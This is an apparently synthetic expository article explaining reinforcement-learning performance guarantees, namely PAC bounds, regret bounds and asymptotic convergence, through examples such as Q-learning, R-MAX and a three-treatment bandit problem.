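# Performance guarantees for reinforcement learning: how PAC bounds, regret bounds and convergence to the optimal policy differ

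## The learning problem and the sequence of errors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. Nobody gives the program the correct answers in advance, so it has to try actions to find out which bring the most reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, online advertising, medical treatment and, more recently, tuning large language models.

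A program that learns by acting makes mistakes while it learns. A performance guarantee is a mathematical theorem that limits those mistakes. Such theorems come in several forms, which overlap less than one might expect. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits how often the program performs badly. A regret bound limits the total reward it loses over a period of time. A convergence result shows that its behaviour eventually approaches the best possible behaviour, usually without a limit on how long this takes.

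### States, actions and episodes

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the state records a patient's health indicators, the action is whether to treat, and the reward might be the level of a biomarker that doctors want to raise. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The learner does not know these probabilities and can only estimate them from what it observes.

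An episode is one complete run of the task. It lasts a fixed number of steps, H, and then the environment resets and a new episode begins. In a health programme that treats every patient for the same number of weeks, for example, each patient is one episode. The reset is important in the theory because a bad episode does not affect where the next one starts.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The action may also depend on the step, because the best treatment with one week left may differ from the best with ten. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode, so an action's effect on later rewards counts as well as its immediate reward. Suppose that a treatment lasts two weeks and that each symptom-free week earns a reward of 1. A mild drug gives a symptom-free first week with probability 0.5 but leaves the patient weak, so that even the best second-week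 treatment succeeds with probability 0.3. A strong drug works in the first week with probability only 0.2 but leaves the patient with a 0.9 chance in the second. The average total reward is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 when starting with the mild drug and 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 when starting with the strong one, so the strong drug is the better first choice even though it is less likely to work in the first week.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general procedure, which works backwards from the last step. It finds the best action in every state at that step, uses the values of those actions to find the best actions one step earlier, and so on to the start. Anyone who knew all the probabilities could compute the best policy this way, without trial and error.

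Most of the theory concerns tabular problems, in which the numbers of states S and actions A are finite and the learner gathers statistics on each state-action pair separately. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps there are 3⁵⁰ possible policies, more than 10²³, but only 150 combinations of state, action and step to learn about. Theorists can therefore prove bounds that grow only polynomially in S, A and H, although the number of policies grows exponentially.

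### The optimality gap

In episode k the learner follows some policy π_k. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, measure its shortfall by the optimality gap:

Δ_k = (expected reward of the best policy) − (expected reward of π_k)

With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the gap is between 0 and H. In the two-week example, a policy that starts with the mild drug and acts optimally afterwards has a gap of 0.3.

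The gap Δ_k is a property of the policy, so it does not change when a patient happens to recover on a bad treatment or fails to recover on the best one. Using expected rewards removes the noise of individual outcomes and ensures that the loss is never negative. Definitions vary slightly. Dann and colleagues average over the states in which an episode can start, while Chen and colleagues compare the two policies from the state in which the episode did start. Nobody who runs the learner sees Δ_k, because computing it requires the probabilities that the learner lacks.

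A learner that runs for ever produces a sequence of gaps Δ_1, Δ_2, Δ_3 and so on. The sequence is random. Each policy depends on earlier data, the data depend on chance, and many learners also toss coins of their own, so a second run on the same problem gives a different sequence. As Dann and colleagues point out, all the usual performance criteria are functions of the distribution of this one sequence. Two quantities do most of the work:

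N_ε = the number of episodes, over all time, in which Δ_k > ε

R(T) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T

The user picks a tolerance ε, and an episode whose gap exceeds ε is an ε-mistake. N_ε counts the ε-mistakes over an unlimited number of episodes and may be infinite. R(T) is the regret after T episodes.

The guarantees can be compared by plotting the gap as a curve against the episode number. Regret is the area under the curve up to episode T, and N_ε is the number of episodes in which the curve is above ε. Convergence to optimality means that the curve approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) add a decreasing upper bound that the curve must not exceed in any episode. Their motivating example is clinical trials, where later patients should get better treatment as data accumulate.

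Any such summary loses information. For example, ten episodes with a gap of 0.20 and a hundred with a gap of 0.02 both add 2 to the regret. Dann and colleagues illustrate why someone might object with the example of drug treatment, where a few large gaps can represent rare, severe complications and many small gaps can represent frequent, minor side effects.

### Four learners and three treatments

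The simplest learning problem has one state and one step per episode. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner never has to plan ahead, because today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run a medical trial without shifting patients towards the drug that seemed to be working. Lattimore and Szepesvári could not point to a clinical trial that had used a bandit algorithm, but Gazi and colleagues now cite several recent trials in which reinforcement learning showed promise for tailoring health support to people in their everyday lives.

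Suppose that three treatments cure patients with probability 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40. Each patient is one episode, with a reward of 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure. The gaps of the three treatments are then 0, 0.02 and 0.20. Each patient adds the gap of the treatment they received to the regret, so a regret of 20 means 20 fewer cures, on average, than if every patient had received the best treatment.

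Four learners face this problem.

- Learner 1 gives the poor treatment to the first 500 patients and the second-best to everyone after them.
- Learner 2 gives the poor treatment to patients 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling each time, and the best treatment to all others.
- Learner 3 has a 5% chance of giving the poor treatment for ever. Otherwise it always gives the best.
- Learner 4 gives the poor treatment to patients 1 to 100 and once more to patient 900,000, and the best treatment to all others.

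| | Regret after 10,000 patients | Regret after 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 290 | 20,090 |
| Learner 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Learner 3 (average over runs) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Learner 4 | 20 | 20.2 |

Learner 1 loses 100 cures on its first 500 patients and 0.02 of a cure on every patient after that. Learner 2 errs 14 times among the first 10,000 patients and 20 times among the first million, losing 0.20 of a cure each time. No single run produces the figures for Learner 3, because its regret after 10,000 patients is 0 in 95% of runs and 2,000 in the other 5%. Learner 4 incurs almost all of its losses by patient 100, then loses another 0.2 of a cure on patient 900,000. Which of these four records is acceptable depends on the criterion.

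### From one problem to a class of problems

These error sequences come from a single problem, so they are not evidence of learning. A program that always prescribes the first treatment on the list has zero regret if that treatment happens to be the best. If the cure rates of the best and the poor treatment are swapped, the same program loses 200,000 cures over a million patients. A guarantee of learning therefore has to hold over a whole class of problems. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this requirement for one kind of PAC bound. For every problem in the class, the learner's final policy must be within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the randomness of both the learner and the environment.

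The guarantee in that statement may fail with probability δ. With δ = 0.05, one run in twenty may break the bound, perhaps because the early data were misleading, and the theorem does not limit the loss in such a run. Many bounds grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a much smaller δ often increases them modestly. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises that logarithm from 3.0 to 7.6.

A minimax bound applies to the hardest problem of a given size. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), for instance, uses minimax regret to mean a limit on expected regret that holds uniformly for every problem with S states, A actions and horizon H. An instance-dependent bound includes features of the particular problem, typically its gaps, so it is smaller for easier problems. It may grow like the logarithm of the number of episodes, while a minimax bound grows like the square root. After a million episodes, the logarithm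 is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, before any constants.

Chen and colleagues explain that an average over n noisy rewards is off by roughly 1/√n, so telling apart two treatments whose cure rates differ by Δ takes something like 1/Δ² patients. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 25 patients for the poor treatment and 2,500 for the second-best. Each mistake with the second-best treatment loses a tenth as many cures on average, but the total loss is still larger, at about 50 cures compared with 5 for the poor treatment.

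Most published bounds use the notation Õ(·), or "O-tilde", which omits constant factors and logarithms. Chen and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm for bandit problems has an expected regret of at most 8√(AT ln(T²/δ)), where δ is a setting of the algorithm. In O-tilde notation, this bound is Õ(√(AT)). For three actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, √(AT) is about 1,700 and the full expression is about 76,700. The notation is therefore useful for comparing growth rates but poorly suited to estimating how many cures a hospital could lose.

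### Exploration bonuses and optimism

A learner that starts with no data needs some rule for when to try an action that looks worse. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a gambler who has pulled each of two levers five times, averaging $4 on the left and $2 on the right, and has ten pulls remaining. The right lever may be worse, or its low average may be due to chance, and the gambler can find out only with more pulls.

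Many algorithms in this field handle the problem by adding an exploration bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus is larger for actions the learner has tried less. In the algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse, the bonus after n tries is √(2 ln(T²/δ)/n). The learner then takes the action whose estimate plus bonus is highest, a rule called optimism.

With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the bonus is 0.78 after 100 patients and 0.08 after 10,000. Suppose the best treatment has cured 60% of 10,000 patients and the second-best 58% of 100. Their scores are 0.68 and 1.36, so the next patient gets the second-best treatment. A cure rate cannot exceed 1, but the algorithm uses the scores only to rank the treatments. Each further trial shrinks the bonus, and if the treatment is worse, its score eventually drops below the best treatment's. In problems with several steps, the algorithm of Dann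 and colleagues attaches such a bonus to every combination of state, action and step, and before each episode it recomputes its policy backwards from the last step.

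## Converging to the optimal policy in the limit

Under the oldest guarantees in reinforcement learning, the learner's optimality gap tends to zero with probability 1 on every problem in a given class. The user does not choose a tolerance ε, a failure probability δ or a number of episodes in advance. Such a guarantee rules out the behaviour of Learner 1, which makes only 500 mistakes at a tolerance of 0.05 but gives the second-best treatment for ever.

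### Q-learning

The classic example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The learner keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total future reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Theorists usually study the method on tasks that never reset, and they keep the total finite with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward n steps away counts only γⁿ times its size. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner changes one entry:

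Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

The expression in square brackets is a new but noisy estimate, and the step size α sets how much weight it gets. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is 1, the largest entry for the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the entry moves from 5 to 5.14.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with probability 1 the whole table converges to the true optimal values. They assumed that rewards are bounded and that the learner tries every state-action pair infinitely often. They also required the step sizes α₁, α₂, … used on each pair to satisfy

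α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The treatment problem shows why the step sizes must shrink at the right speed. Each patient is a single step, so the fresh estimate is 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure. With α_n = 1/n, the entry for a treatment is the ordinary average of its results, and both conditions hold. With α_n = 1/n², the steps shrink too fast, so the first patient's outcome keeps at least half of the total weight however many patients follow. With a constant α of 0.1, the estimate of a 0.60 cure rate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is far too much to rank the treatment reliably above one with a rate of 0.58.

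In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of experience on a card in a deck, and define an artificial decision process that replays cards from the deck. The Q-learning table after n steps contains exactly the optimal values of the artificial process built from those n cards. As the deck grows, the artificial process approaches the real one, so its optimal values approach the real optimal values. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) has since given a proof of the convergence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

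Watkins and Dayan regarded trying every state-action pair infinitely often as the most important condition, and argued that no method could be sure of finding the optimal policy without it. Their theorem also requires the value estimates to be stored in a table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the estimates are stored in another form.

### Estimates, behaviour and average reward

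The theorem covers the learner's table of values, not how the learner acts. As Kearns and Singh pointed out in 1998, the classical convergence results assume that an arbitrary exploration policy generates the data. A learner that always picks its actions at random satisfies the conditions, and its table converges to the correct values even though it never uses them to choose an action.

A *greedy* policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. When the table converges, the greedy policy becomes optimal in the limit (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). But a learner that has to keep trying every action does not always follow the greedy policy. This makes it easy to confuse three kinds of convergence: that of the estimates, that of the behaviour, and that of the average reward to the best possible. The three learners below show the difference in the treatment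 problem. They all run Q-learning with α_n = 1/n and give the treatment with the highest estimate except when they explore.

| When the learner explores | Estimates converge | Behaviour converges | Average reward becomes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 10%, for ever | Yes | No | No |
| At patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, taking the three treatments in turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| With probability 1/k at patient k | Yes | Yes | Yes |

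The learner that explores 10% of the time does so by picking one of the three treatments at random. Even with perfect estimates, its gap on every patient is 0.1 × (0 + 0.02 + 0.20)/3, or about 0.0073, which means roughly 7,300 lost cures per million patients. The learner that explores at doubling intervals loses almost nothing on average, but its gap keeps returning to 0.20. Only exploration that fades to zero without ever stopping achieves all three properties.

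In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) call exploration "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if the learner tries every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and the probability of a non-greedy action tends to zero. Exploring with probability c/n(s) meets both conditions, where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and c is between 0 and 1.

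Their main theorem is about SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each entry with the value of the action the learner actually takes next instead of the best available one. SARSA therefore learns the value of its own behaviour, including exploration. In a three-state example, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the learner never explores. If it acts at random half the time, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, because the first action leads to a state where a random choice can lose reward. SARSA's estimates can converge to the optimal values only if its behaviour also becomes optimal. Singh and colleagues proved that both happen under GLIE exploration, provided that the learner can get from every state to every other. They also noted that as exploration fades, the learner adapts more slowly if the environment changes.

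### Beyond Markov decision processes

Q-learning's convergence guarantee relies on the Markov assumption and a finite list of states. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked how much of the guarantee holds without them. They considered every environment whose responses a computer program could generate deterministically, however long its memory. There are no resets, so they compare values from the current step onwards, given the history so far. V*_n is the highest discounted future reward available at step n, and V_n is the discounted future reward the agent's own policy will obtain, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

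- A policy is **strongly asymptotically optimal** if V*_n − V_n tends to 0 in every environment of the class.
- It is **weakly asymptotically optimal** if the average of V*_t − V_t over the first n steps tends to 0 in every environment of the class.

An agent that meets the weak definition may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero. Both definitions compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also notes.

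Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for this class under any computable discounting. Suppose an agent can play "up", which always pays 1/2, or "down", which pays nothing. To converge to the optimal policy, it must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". Now suppose the environment changes from that point on, so that a long enough run of "down" (29 steps for a discount factor of 0.99) unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never plays such a run, so it never observes the change, and its value stays at or below 1/2 while at least 3/4 is available.

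Weak asymptotic optimality is possible under some discount schemes but not others. For the usual discounting by powers of γ, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that lists all the environments in the class and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step t it also starts, with probability 1/t, a burst of random actions lasting about log t steps. The bursts become rare enough not to lower its average performance in the limit, and long enough to find any hidden reward that matters. If the weight on step k is instead 1/(k(k+1)), no agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. Half of the remaining weight at step t then lies beyond step 2t, so an agent would repeatedly have to explore for as many steps as it has already taken, which would lower its average performance.

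The successful agent is not computable, and Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic computable policy can achieve the same guarantee. Their counterexample is an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program picks. They did not consider this a serious problem, since the environment is roughly as complex as the agent and has to be designed specifically to defeat it. For smaller classes of environments, including a large family of finite Markov decision processes, their agent can run on a computer with a source of random numbers.

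*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later showed that the strong definition can be met. Its agent's value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones, if the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead. This is compatible with the 2011 theorem, which treats a policy as a fixed function of the history. The theorem's proof needs a definite moment after which long runs of "down" cease, so that the altered environment can start there. The newer agent explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more, so nobody can work out such a moment beforehand. Optimality is easier to reach in small classes of environments. For a finite list of deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally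 at every step. It acts as if the most favorable environment consistent with its observations were the true one, and those observations can rule out only finitely many environments.

### The missing rate

All these theorems leave out how long convergence takes. Suppose that a learner has a gap of 1 in its first two episodes and of 1/log k in every episode k after that, with the natural logarithm. Its gap tends to zero, so it satisfies the guarantee. The gap exceeds ε until episode e^(1/ε), which gives the following numbers of ε-mistakes:

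- N_ε = 22,026 for ε = 0.1
- N_ε ≈ 485 million for ε = 0.05
- N_ε ≈ 5 × 10²¹ for ε = 0.02

Halving the tolerance ε squares the number of mistakes, N_ε, and this number can grow even faster. With a gap of 1/log log k, N_ε has 9,566 digits at a tolerance of 0.1. The learner still converges, because convergence only requires N_ε to be finite for every ε.

This can happen even under a proven guarantee, as with the learner that explores with probability 1/k. It explores on average 14 times in the first million patients. If early bad luck has put the second-best treatment in the lead, the learner tries the best one only about five times in that million.

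Convergence does imply sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per episode, R(T)/T, tends to zero. The proof takes two lines. Pick any η > 0 and let K be the last episode with a gap above η, which exists because the gap converges. No gap exceeds H, so

R(T) ≤ KH + ηT, and hence R(T)/T ≤ KH/T + η

The right-hand side is below 2η once T exceeds KH/η, and η can be as small as we like. Sublinear regret may still be large. The 1/log k learner has regret of about 78,600 after a million episodes, about 79 times a bound equal to the square root of the number of episodes.

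The reverse implication fails because regret is the sum of the gaps, regardless of when they occur. Learner 2 has very little regret, but its gap returns to 0.20 at every power of two and so never converges.

### Putting numbers on convergence

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that in practice people usually care more about immediate behaviour than about behaviour in the limit. Much recent work on the same algorithms bounds their performance after a finite number of steps, but most of these results require fixing the length of the run in advance.

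Chen and colleagues bound the number of samples Q-learning needs for an accurate final table. If the learner can sample every state-action pair at will, about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples bring every entry within ε of its true value with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 30 million samples. With γ = 0.99 it is 300 billion. They also show that plain Q-learning with standard step sizes cannot avoid the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), although methods that first estimate the transition probabilities need only the third power. Q-learning needs more samples because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which is too high on average, and the excess feeds into later updates.

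If the data come from one continuous run under a fixed policy, 1/μ replaces the number of pairs SA in the formula, where μ is the share of time the run spends on its least visited pair. If that pair comes up once in 10,000 steps, the factor rises from 30 to 10,000. The formula also has a separate term for the time it takes for the run's starting point to stop mattering. The step sizes depend on the planned number of steps T and may be constant. This doesn't contradict the 1992 theorem, which forbids constant step sizes, because the bound applies to the table at time T and not in the limit. The bound also covers only the estimates, since the policy that gathers the data never improves.

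Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, obtained a rate for the policy itself. They studied a policy-gradient type of method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions after each batch of data. Earlier guarantees of this kind mostly covered the average or the best of all the policies along the way, but a user would deploy the policy after the final update, called the "last iterate". According to Ju and Lan, recent last-iterate results for policy-gradient methods and Q-learning held only in expectation. They proved that after k updates the last policy is within order 1/√k of optimal with high probability. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many updates, whereas a learner whose error shrinks as 1/log k has to square its number of episodes.

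Their method needs no deliberate exploration, but it requires an optimal policy that keeps visiting every state. The sample bound includes a factor equal to the inverse cube of the share of time this policy spends in its least-visited state. If that share is 1%, the factor is a million. The step size again depends on k, so the theorem covers only the final policy of a run whose length is chosen in advance.

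A user who wants convergence as well as finite-time bounds can run such a method in stages, each more accurate than the last. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, did this for tasks where the aim is to reach a target state with the highest possible probability. A PAC guarantee for these tasks requires some prior knowledge, such as a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. In stage k, their algorithm guesses that this limit is 1/2ᵏ and aims for a policy within ε = 1/2ᵏ of optimal, with failure probability δ = 1/2ᵏ.

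As k grows, the guess eventually drops below the true lower limit, and from then on every stage has a valid PAC guarantee. The tolerance ε also eventually drops below the difference in value between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within ε of optimal is exactly optimal. The failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies from some stage on, which is a stronger result than the gap tending to zero.

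That stage depends on quantities the learner does not know. For 10 states, 3 actions and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/10, the worst-case bound on the difference between policies gives a stage of about 280, and the work per stage grows quickly. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy had stabilised by stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the computed upper and lower bounds on the policy's value did not begin to converge until around stage 16, so a user without outside knowledge could not have known that the policy was already optimal.

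The guarantee also covers only the policies that the algorithm outputs, not how it acts while learning. Its simulations keep choosing random actions at a fixed rate in every stage, which is harmless in a simulator but would matter if each run treated a real patient. The Uniform-PAC guarantee of Dann and colleagues instead covers behaviour during learning. It bounds the number of ε-mistakes the learner makes for every ε at once, which yields both convergence and a rate.

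## PAC bounds: limiting the number of bad episodes

Unlike a convergence theorem, a PAC bound lets a hospital work out how many patients could get a bad treatment before the learner settles down. The user chooses the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ, and the theorem gives the amount of experience that is enough, as a function of ε, δ and the size of the problem.

The name comes from supervised learning, where a program studies labelled examples and then labels new ones. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of that task, the learner must be "approximately correct" (its error is at most ε) and must "probably" achieve this (it fails with probability at most δ). Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues for extending the idea to settings where data are scarce or mistakes are serious. A clinical trial cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment for thousands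 of episodes while an algorithm converges, and nobody should adopt a treatment policy learned from hospital records without a quantified assurance that it improves on current practice.

### Counting mistakes or handing over a policy

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two ways in which reinforcement learning is harder than supervised learning. The learner's actions determine which data it gets, and there is no sharp boundary between training and testing. Researchers have dealt with the missing boundary in two ways, and call both kinds of result (ε, δ)-PAC.

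The mistake-count form does without a boundary. Kakade counted the time steps at which the learner's current behaviour, judged from the state it is in, is worth at least ε less than the best possible behaviour. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, defined an efficient learner as one that keeps this count below a polynomial with high probability. Dann and colleagues state the episodic version:

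With probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)), where F is a polynomial.

The limit on bad episodes is the same whether the learner runs for ten thousand episodes or forever, which Kakade singled out as the crucial feature. However, Strehl and colleagues note that the definition does not restrict when the learner makes mistakes or how large they are. At ε = 0.05, a gap of 0.06 and a gap of 0.20 each count as one mistake.

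In the output form of PAC, learning ends when the learner recommends a policy. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) describes such a learner as having rules for exploring, for deciding when to stop, and for recommending a policy. The recommended policy must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee applies only to the recommended policy, not to the learner's performance while exploring. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proved the first polynomial guarantee of this kind in 1994, for learners that can reset to a starting state.

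The output form resembles a conventional drug trial. Suppose that a hospital gives each of three treatments to 4,000 patients and then recommends the one with the most cures. The 4,000 patients on the poor treatment count as mistakes in the mistake-count form with ε = 0.05, but they do not matter in the output form. Learner 4 makes only 101 such mistakes, but the last one comes at patient 900,000, and the hospital can never declare the learning finished.

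### Why the number of mistakes is finite

The classic proof concerns R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced. Kakade analysed versions of it for tasks without resets, as did Strehl and colleagues. The same argument is a little simpler for tasks with episodes.

The learner counts its visits to each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step. A combination is "known" after m visits, a number the user sets in advance. The learner then builds a model of the task, using the average rewards and transition frequencies from the first m visits for known combinations. For unknown ones, it assumes the largest reward that the rest of the episode could bring. It computes the best policy for this model, follows it, and computes a new one only when another combination becomes known.

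The proof has five steps.

1. *Known combinations are accurate.* If m is large enough, then with high probability the estimates shift the value of any policy by at most ε/4.
2. *The model is optimistic.* Replacing the unknown parts of the task with the best imaginable outcome can only raise a policy's value. The policy the learner picks therefore has a value in the model of at least the true optimum minus ε/4.
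3. *The model can mislead in only two ways.* The policy's real value may be lower than its value in the model because of estimation error, which costs at most another ε/4, or because the episode runs into an unknown combination, which costs at most H. If the second event has probability p_k in episode k, then Δ_k ≤ ε/2 + H p_k.
4. *A bad episode is a chance to learn.* If p_k is at most ε/(2H), the gap is at most ε. Every ε-mistake therefore has a probability above ε/(2H) of reaching an unknown combination.
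5. *The chances run out.* Each of the SAH combinations becomes known after m visits, so the learner can make at most SAHm visits to unknown ones. An event with probability above ε/(2H) cannot fail to happen for ever. After roughly SAHm × 2H/ε bad episodes, with an extra factor for log(1/δ), the learner has almost certainly used up all of these visits.

For example, with H = 5 and ε = 0.5, every bad episode has more than a 5% chance of reaching an unknown combination, so the learner has at most about 20 bad episodes, on average, for each visit that adds to its knowledge.

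The learner does not know which case of step 4 applies. It never has to choose between exploring and exploiting, because the same policy either earns a near-optimal reward or is likely to reach something new. Kakade built on an earlier algorithm by Kearns and Singh that made this choice explicitly.

To keep the error in a policy's value below ε/4 over H steps, the learner needs to estimate the S transition probabilities with a total error of about ε/H². This requires m to be roughly SH⁴/ε² visits, ignoring constants and logarithms, which gives about S²AH⁶/ε³ mistakes. Strehl and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for R-MAX on discounted tasks, S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

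Their version also lets the user bring in prior knowledge. The learner can start its estimate for an untried action at any value certain not to be too low, instead of at the largest possible reward. Suppose the hospital already knows that the poor treatment cures at most half of all patients. The learner then starts that treatment at 0.5 instead of 1, finds that the other two do better, and almost certainly never tries it. At ε = 0.05, this removes all the mistakes.

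### Two coins and the cost of accuracy

One of the three factors of 1/ε in the R-MAX bound comes from step 4, where each mistake has only a small chance of producing information. Later methods for episodic tasks avoid this factor. The other two are unavoidable because any learner has to tell nearly equal options apart.

Suppose that a coin is either fair or lands heads 52% of the time. After 100 tosses, the share of heads typically differs from the true probability by 5 percentage points, so a guess based on it is wrong about 42% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes about 6,800 tosses. If the biased coin lands heads 51% of the time instead, it takes about 27,000. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tosses, as in the 1/Δ² rule for comparing treatments. A better analysis of the tosses would not help, because the evidence from each toss is proportional to the square of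 the difference.

The hard example in the lower-bound proof of Chen and colleagues shows how the number of steps H enters. The learner earns 1 for every step it spends in a good state. At each step it has a chance of about 1/H of dropping out, after which it earns nothing until the episode ends. At every step, one of the A actions lowers that chance by about ε/H². Dropping out costs at most H, so a wrong action at one step costs about ε/H, and wrong actions at every step cost about ε. The learner therefore has to compare coins that land heads with probability 1/H and differ by only ε/H². The number of tosses this requires is the variance, about 1/H, divided by the square of the difference:

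(1/H) / (ε/H²)² = H³/ε²

The learner needs this many tosses for each of the A actions. Each episode gives one toss at every step, so covering all H steps takes no extra episodes. If the task has S such states and each episode starts in only one of them, the total is about SAH³/ε² episodes.

This is the minimax rate for the output form, and the upper bounds now match it. Chen and colleagues report that the MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy within about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithms, for every ε between 0 and H. Earlier proofs of this rate covered only very large numbers of episodes. MVP resembles the optimistic algorithms described earlier, but it re-estimates a combination's transition probabilities only when its number of visits reaches a power of two. A learner that could sample any state and action at will, as in a simulator, would need as much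 data.

The rate grows with S, whereas the R-MAX bound grows with S². In 2003, Kakade had already found a similar gap between an upper bound that grew with S² and a lower bound that grew with S, and correctly suggested that a learner might not need an accurate model of the whole task. To compare two actions, the learner needs the average value of the states each one leads to. This is one number per action, and the learner can estimate it well long before it can accurately estimate all S transition probabilities.

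Two gaps remain. The first is a logarithmic factor between the upper and lower bounds. *Closing the Log Gap* gives the first algorithm that matches the lower bound of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² up to a constant factor, but only for some ranges of ε and δ. The second is that, according to Chen and colleagues, nobody has yet proved an optimal rate that holds from the first episode onwards for episodic tasks whose transition probabilities are the same at every step, or for discounted tasks that never reset.

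The number of episodes needed grows slowly with the number of goals. A hospital may want one policy that maximises cures, another that minimises side effects and a third that balances the two. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that returns an ε-optimal policy for each of M reward functions after about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes, again up to further logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so a thousand goals require about seven times the single-goal rate. If the user cannot list the reward functions in advance, the learner has to prepare for all of them, which according to Steier increases the number of episodes by an additional factor of S.

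### Learners that stop on purpose

A PAC bound for one value of ε does not limit gaps smaller than ε. Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm may have a gap of more than ε/2 in every episode and still be (ε, δ)-PAC. After its first 500 patients, Learner 1 has a permanent gap of 0.02, which does not count as a mistake at ε = 0.05. That tolerance allows a loss of up to 50,000 cures per million patients. At ε = 0.01, the same learner makes infinitely many mistakes.

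Learner 1 is invented, but real PAC algorithms can behave the same way. Suppose the hospital runs R-MAX on the three treatments with ε = δ = 0.05. A standard inequality shows that m = 3,830 patients per treatment is enough to bring all three estimated cure rates within 0.025 of the truth with 95% probability. The learner gives each treatment to 3,830 patients, then gives everybody else the one with the highest observed cure rate. The second-best treatment has about a 4% chance of coming out ahead. If it does, the learner prescribes it forever, because R-MAX uses only the first m results for each treatment.

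A PAC bound is easier to prove if the learner eventually stops revising its estimates. Every estimate has some chance of being badly wrong, and these chances must add up to no more than δ. If the learner makes one final estimate for each combination of state and action, δ can be divided among those estimates, but keeping the total within δ takes more delicate mathematics if the learner revises them forever.

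Delayed Q-learning, the other algorithm that Strehl and colleagues analyse, stops learning for a similar reason. It starts every entry in its table too high, waits for m visits, and then lowers the entry only if it would drop by at least a fixed amount. An entry cannot fall below zero, so each one changes a limited number of times. Dann and colleagues name several more PAC algorithms that need ε in advance and eventually stop improving. They add that removing the stopping rule would not fix these algorithms, because the confidence intervals they use hold for only finitely many episodes.

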